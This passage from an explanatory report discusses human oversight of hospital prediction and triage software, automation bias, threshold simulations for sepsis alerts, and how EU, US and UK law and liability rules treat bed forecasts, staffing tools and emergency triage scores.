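Green argues that frequent overrides are not a remedy. If an agency trusts an algorithm only when people keep correcting it, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He proposes institutional oversight before deployment. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a committee that includes night staff and patients and can refuse a purchase.

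Approval before deployment puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool. But a committee that meets in October can't know about a nursing home outbreak in January, and a model that passed its tests may become less accurate within weeks, so someone still has to monitor it and act on new information. Green's evidence also comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, where people seldom learn quickly whether they were right, whereas a bed manager finds out the next morning. Human correction sometimes works, as in an evaluation Green cites of a child-welfare algorithm, where staff overrode many of its errors.

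He would still keep people in some decisions, and he asks agencies to keep monitoring overrides after adoption. He disagrees with the usual policies mainly about the burden of proof. He would assume that oversight fails until tests show that it works, instead of accepting it unless someone shows that it fails. Given the experiments on automation bias, his assumption is the safer one for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model.

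### Steps that are better automated

Green's framework sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he favors leaving it mostly to the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would have people decide alone. In between, he would have people make the decision and use the algorithm only where tests show that it helps them. Deciding how many beds to open in a surge belongs in this middle group.

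Reordering gloves is a good candidate for automation. Suppose a ward uses 12 boxes a day and a delivery takes two days. Software that orders more when the stock falls to 40 boxes leaves a margin of 16. If it orders ten boxes too many, they sit on a shelf and the next order comes later. A manager who approves the order adds nothing unless she has information that isn't in the stock system. Thirty such approvals at a minute each take half an hour that she could spend allocating beds.

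The step may no longer be low-stakes in an outbreak. If the ward's use doubles to 24 boxes a day, it needs 48 to last until the delivery, so an order placed at 40 comes too late. The software should base the reorder point on recent or forecast use. It should also alert a person when an order is far above normal or the supplier can't fill it. If there are too few gloves for every ward, deciding which wards go short needs human judgement.

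Managers lose little skill they will need later when a hospital automates counting glove boxes. The hospital should be slower to automate discharge estimates, even though each one seems minor, because making them helps staff recognize a bad forecast.

### Judging the joint decision

Much hospital software flags patients to make someone more likely to act, and a limited number of staff then do what they can. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, April 2026) shows that a more accurate model can produce worse results in such a system.

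In one example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of requesting a service, and a flag raises that chance to 60%. The model ranks everyone perfectly by need, and when requests exceed places, the places go to requesters at random. The table shows how many people who need the service would receive it on average under these assumptions, if each person's score is their probability of needing it.

| Share of people flagged | Expected requests | People in need served with 20 places | People in need served with 40 places |
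|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

The best threshold for flagging people depends on the number of places available, even when the model's accuracy stays the same. Flagging too few people leaves places empty, while flagging too many lets people with less need take places from those with more. Flagging the top 60% serves twice as many people in need with 40 places as with 20. A hospital that agrees on thresholds before a surge should therefore set different ones for nights with many nurses and nights with few.

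Chan and colleagues then simulated sepsis alerts using records from eight New York hospitals. A physician assistant covered 200 patients per shift and could check only some of them. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients identified up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 identified an average of 13% more cases than one with an AUROC of 0.826. The model with the lower AUROC was better at picking out the sickest patients, and how it ranked the others hardly mattered when the assistant could check so few.

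This was a simulation, and the chances that the assistant would check a patient were estimated with a clinician's help. In the basic model, staff are no more likely to request a check for an unflagged patient who is sick than for one who is well, though experienced nurses should do better. In an extension, groups with greater need also make more requests without a flag. The best policy then flags fewer people because the unprompted requests are more often worth a place, so the right number of alerts depends partly on how much staff already know.

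A hospital can't learn any of this by testing the software alone. *MDEF-AI* notes that two clinical software systems with identical technical performance may lead to entirely different outcomes, depending on how clinicians use them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for written cases. The experiment compares how often they chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI.

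The bed manager's record allows a similar comparison. Her first estimates show roughly what she would have done alone, the recommendations show what would have happened if the hospital had simply followed the software, and the beds she opened show what she decided after seeing the advice. If her final decisions leave more patients waiting than the recommendations would have, the hospital should change her role or how it presents the advice, even if she often overrides it and always explains why.

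## Who is answerable, and what does the law require?

The law is generally stricter about software that affects identifiable people than about software that predicts totals. Suppose a hospital uses three tools in an influenza surge. One forecasts how many beds a ward will need on Friday, another recommends how many nurses to have on duty, and the third ranks emergency department patients by urgency. Different legal duties apply to these tools, even if one supplier built all three from the same records.

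| Law | Forecast of ward occupancy | Nurse-staffing recommendation | Score that ranks emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if it judges individual nurses | High-risk |
| EU limits on automated decisions | Don't cover a total | May apply if it in effect decides who works | May apply if staff rely on it heavily |
| US medical-device law | Exempt as administrative software | Exempt as administrative software | A device unless it meets four criteria |
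| US rule on discrimination by care tools (2024) | Generally outside | Outside | Inside |
| UK medical-device rules | Generally outside | Generally outside | A device if it has a medical purpose |

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One entry on its list of high-risk uses covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this entry to software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment, but not to software that estimates healing time for managing rooms and beds. A ward forecast is similar to the second example, so it probably falls outside the entry too.

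Whether the staffing tool is high-risk depends on whether it assesses individual nurses. A recommendation to have 22 nurses on duty does not. Software that also chooses whom to call would still fall outside the Act's employment entry, on the draft's reasoning, if it used only neutral facts such as availability and required qualifications. But under the draft, a scheduler is high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality or by how often they accept shifts. Software trained to predict which nurses will accept a shift, so that the hospital can make fewer calls, would probably be high-risk too.

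A hospital can't avoid these duties by having a nurse approve each ranking. According to the European Commission, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. The Act makes an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, and the person's role can help show that a task qualifies. However, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the exception never applies to software that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, including health. A score for how urgently someone needs a doctor seems to fit that definition.

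The European Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and it isn't binding. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, said a final version was expected by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called it a draft on November 12.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage score may belong to both groups, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft as imposing both sets of duties at once.

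Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A supplier could therefore postpone its duties by leaving an old design alone. This is a bad incentive for suppliers of hospital software, which tends to become less accurate without updates. The strength of the incentive will depend largely on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant change.

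### Who has to make oversight work?

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

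The Act sets a modest standard for automation bias. It requires suppliers only to help people stay aware of the bias, although the German engineering association VDE lists "prevention of automation bias" among the requirements. In the Pakistan trial, trained physicians still did much worse when given flawed advice. A hospital could warn and train its staff and still have no evidence that they catch more mistakes.

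The Act places the following duties on the hospital, which it calls the deployer, and not on the nurse who reads the screen. The hospital must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarizes. The Act also mentions "necessary support" without defining it, and a night manager could reasonably argue that this includes ten uninterrupted minutes to review the system's output. The hospital must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell patients when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

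The Act imposes few duties for an ordinary forecast. Legal 500 reports that since February 2025 organizations have had to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, which would apply to bed planners. But a hospital can change a tool's legal status by using it differently. The software at University College London Hospitals, for example, estimates each patient's chance of admission and adds up the chances. If an EU hospital bought such software to forecast beds but used the individual chances to decide whom to treat first, it would turn a forecast into a triage system and, under Article 25, take on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

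### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A ruling about credit scores makes it risky for hospitals to assume that a nurse's approval always means a decision is not based solely on automated processing.

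In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

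The CJEU was partly concerned that borrowers couldn't get an explanation if only the bank's action counted as a decision. They couldn't demand one from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An emergency department differs because the same hospital usually runs the software and employs the nurse, so the patient knows whom to ask. A court could limit the ruling to cases with a separate scoring company. According to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data-protection authority took a broader view on the day of the judgment, saying that an AI system's suggestions could also count as decisions if they play a significant role in the process.

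The broader view is safer for a hospital to plan around. Suppose its nurses follow the ranking for 990 of every 1,000 patients. That looks much like the banks' behavior, but the nurses may have examined each patient and agreed. If they sometimes record their own ranking before they see the score, the hospital has evidence of whether they made their own judgement or just followed the score. Without such a record, it would struggle to show that their judgement made any difference.

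Triage scores use health data, and the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with the patient's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. A patient struggling to breathe can't properly consider a consent form. Unless a suitable law exists, the hospital needs to be able to show that a nurse really makes the decision.

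Patients may also be entitled to an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a phone company refused an Austrian woman a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she had a right to know, in terms she could understand, how the agency had used her data to reach the result. Telling an emergency patient only that an algorithm ranked them ninth would not be enough. A forecast that 40 beds will be occupied requires no such explanation because it isn't a decision about anyone, but the hospital must still handle the records behind it lawfully.

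### United States: an exemption for advice that people can check

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under US device law, by contrast, a professional's ability to check the advice helps exempt software from regulation as a medical device.

Congress created the exemption in 2016 with four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyzes medical images or certain signals does not qualify. Exempt software must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion, which requires that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it.

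The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these criteria on January 6, 2026. Its commissioner said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, and that the agency issued it without seeking public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size.

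An emergency score could easily fail the criteria for the exemption. A model that reads the electrical signal from a heart monitor would fall outside it. A model for urgent decisions might too, since JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. For example, a triage nurse with a minute per patient can't review how a model weighed 40 inputs.

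The last criterion also depends on what the supplier intends and makes possible, which may differ from what staff do. The dermatology physicians who saw a language model's sources could review the basis for its answers, yet they often gave up correct answers when they believed a source supported the model. Exempting advice that people can check is reasonable if they do check it, but the supplier doesn't have to show that they do.

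The ward forecast and the staffing recommendation don't need this exemption because a separate part of the same law excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility, including admissions, business analytics and inventory management. The FDA therefore has little authority over a forecast that leaves a ward four nurses short, although the shortage could harm more patients than one mistaken score.

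### Discrimination, transparency and state laws

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". By May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools used factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covered simple flowcharts as well as AI, so it could apply to the scores in crisis standards of care.

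The department's explanation of the rule excluded tools for staffing, patient scheduling and supply management because they don't support clinical decisions, but included tools that allocate resources to particular patients. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. The University of Chicago's hospital planned to assign case managers by predicted length of stay. It would have used the predictions to manage its beds, but they would also have determined which patients got help. The general ban on discrimination applies to a hospital's programs whichever category a tool falls into.

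From January 2025, another federal rule required companies with federally certified health-record systems to let users see details of the predictive tools they supplied, such as what data they had trained a model on and how they had tested it for validity and fairness. The rule could cover a bed forecast if it came with the record system. In December 2025, the office responsible proposed dropping these requirements. Whatever the outcome, a hospital can ask for the same details in its contracts, including those with suppliers the rule never covered.

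Some state laws set minimum staffing levels that hospitals must meet regardless of what their software recommends. California requires at least one nurse for every four patients in an emergency department and for every two in intensive care. If 24 emergency patients are present and the software recommends five nurses, the manager needs a sixth. The state temporarily let hospitals assign more patients to each nurse during the COVID-19 surge of winter 2020–21, so the software must allow managers to update the ratio. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients about any use of AI in their care, though in an emergency providers may do so afterward. This would probably cover a triage score but not a bed forecast, which doesn't concern a particular patient.

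### United Kingdom: safety files and public records

Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A score based on how sick patients are would probably qualify, while a forecast of occupied beds generally would not.

The NHS has its own clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards to patients and record how it has reduced them, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organization that uses the software. DCB0160 is especially relevant to human oversight because the danger often comes from local practices that a supplier may not know about, such as having one bed manager cover two sites at night.

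British data-protection law has also moved away from the EU's wording. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The extent of profiling is relevant to whether involvement is meaningful. Clicking "approve" on every ranking is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

The government requires its departments and many national agencies to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. This requirement doesn't generally cover individual hospital trusts, so patients may find it easier to learn about a national forecasting tool than about a score their own hospital uses to rank them.

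### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a bed manager accepts a model's recommendation to open three beds, but the hospital needs six and a patient deteriorates in a corridor. As Green warned, the hospital may blame the manager instead of the people who chose the software.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, even if she had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, and operators thought this meant the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, even though the information they had in the control room was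 misleading.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A supplier therefore has a reason to write "verify every recommendation before acting". A hospital nurse who places 30 patients in a shift may be unable to do this, in which case the instruction mainly puts her in breach.

These grounds don't excuse every manager. If the screen plainly showed that the data were nine hours old, and the manager had the time and authority to phone the emergency department, not phoning was her error. An inquiry should establish what she could have known and done that night. If she could have known and done very little, disciplining her won't prevent the next failure.

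### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom generally judge negligence by whether someone acted with reasonable care, given what they knew or should have known, so neither following the software nor overriding it is a complete defense. A manager may fall short of that standard by following a forecast that visibly leaves out half the emergency department, but opening three extra beds because a nearby hospital is diverting ambulances is reasonable even if the patients never come.

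The two mistakes leave different evidence, however. When a manager overrides good advice, the log shows the warning and her decision to reject it. When she follows bad advice, she can point to a tool that her employer bought and told her to use. That gives her another reason to follow advice she doubts. A short note of her reasons, written at the time, helps correct this because it shows what she knew before anyone knew the outcome.

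A hospital manager will seldom pay damages for negligence herself. Employers are usually liable for the negligence of staff acting within their jobs, so the claim goes to the hospital or its insurer. She can still lose her job or, if she is a nurse, her license, and she may reasonably fear those consequences more than a lawsuit.

The hospital itself can also be at fault. It chooses the software, sets the staffing budget and decides how many people must approve an override. In many US states, a hospital has a direct duty to provide safe systems and competent staff. If executives knew that a forecast missed most sudden rises in workload and still cut the reserve of nurses, a claim against the hospital would address the cause better than one against the manager on duty.

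Suppliers are often harder to hold liable. Their contracts may limit their liability or make the hospital responsible for checking all output, and US courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product under liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the supplier was careless. A court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

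But even a well-calibrated forecast is sometimes wrong, so one wrong forecast does not show that the software is defective. The injured patient would need evidence from many nights, showing, for example, that shortages occurred on 30% of the nights when the software put the chance at 10%. The supplier and the hospital hold those records, so the patient's case may depend on whether the court orders disclosure.

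Causation is usually hardest to prove for the tools that affect the most people. If a score places a patient with sepsis ninth in line, lawyers can compare when a doctor saw him with when a doctor should have seen him. If a staffing recommendation is two nurses too low, 80 patients may each wait a little longer, and one who would otherwise have lived may die. Her family would have to show that one of the missing nurses would have reached her in time. The forecast and the staffing tool, which are subject to the fewest legal requirements before anything goes wrong, are therefore also the least likely to lead to a successful claim afterward.
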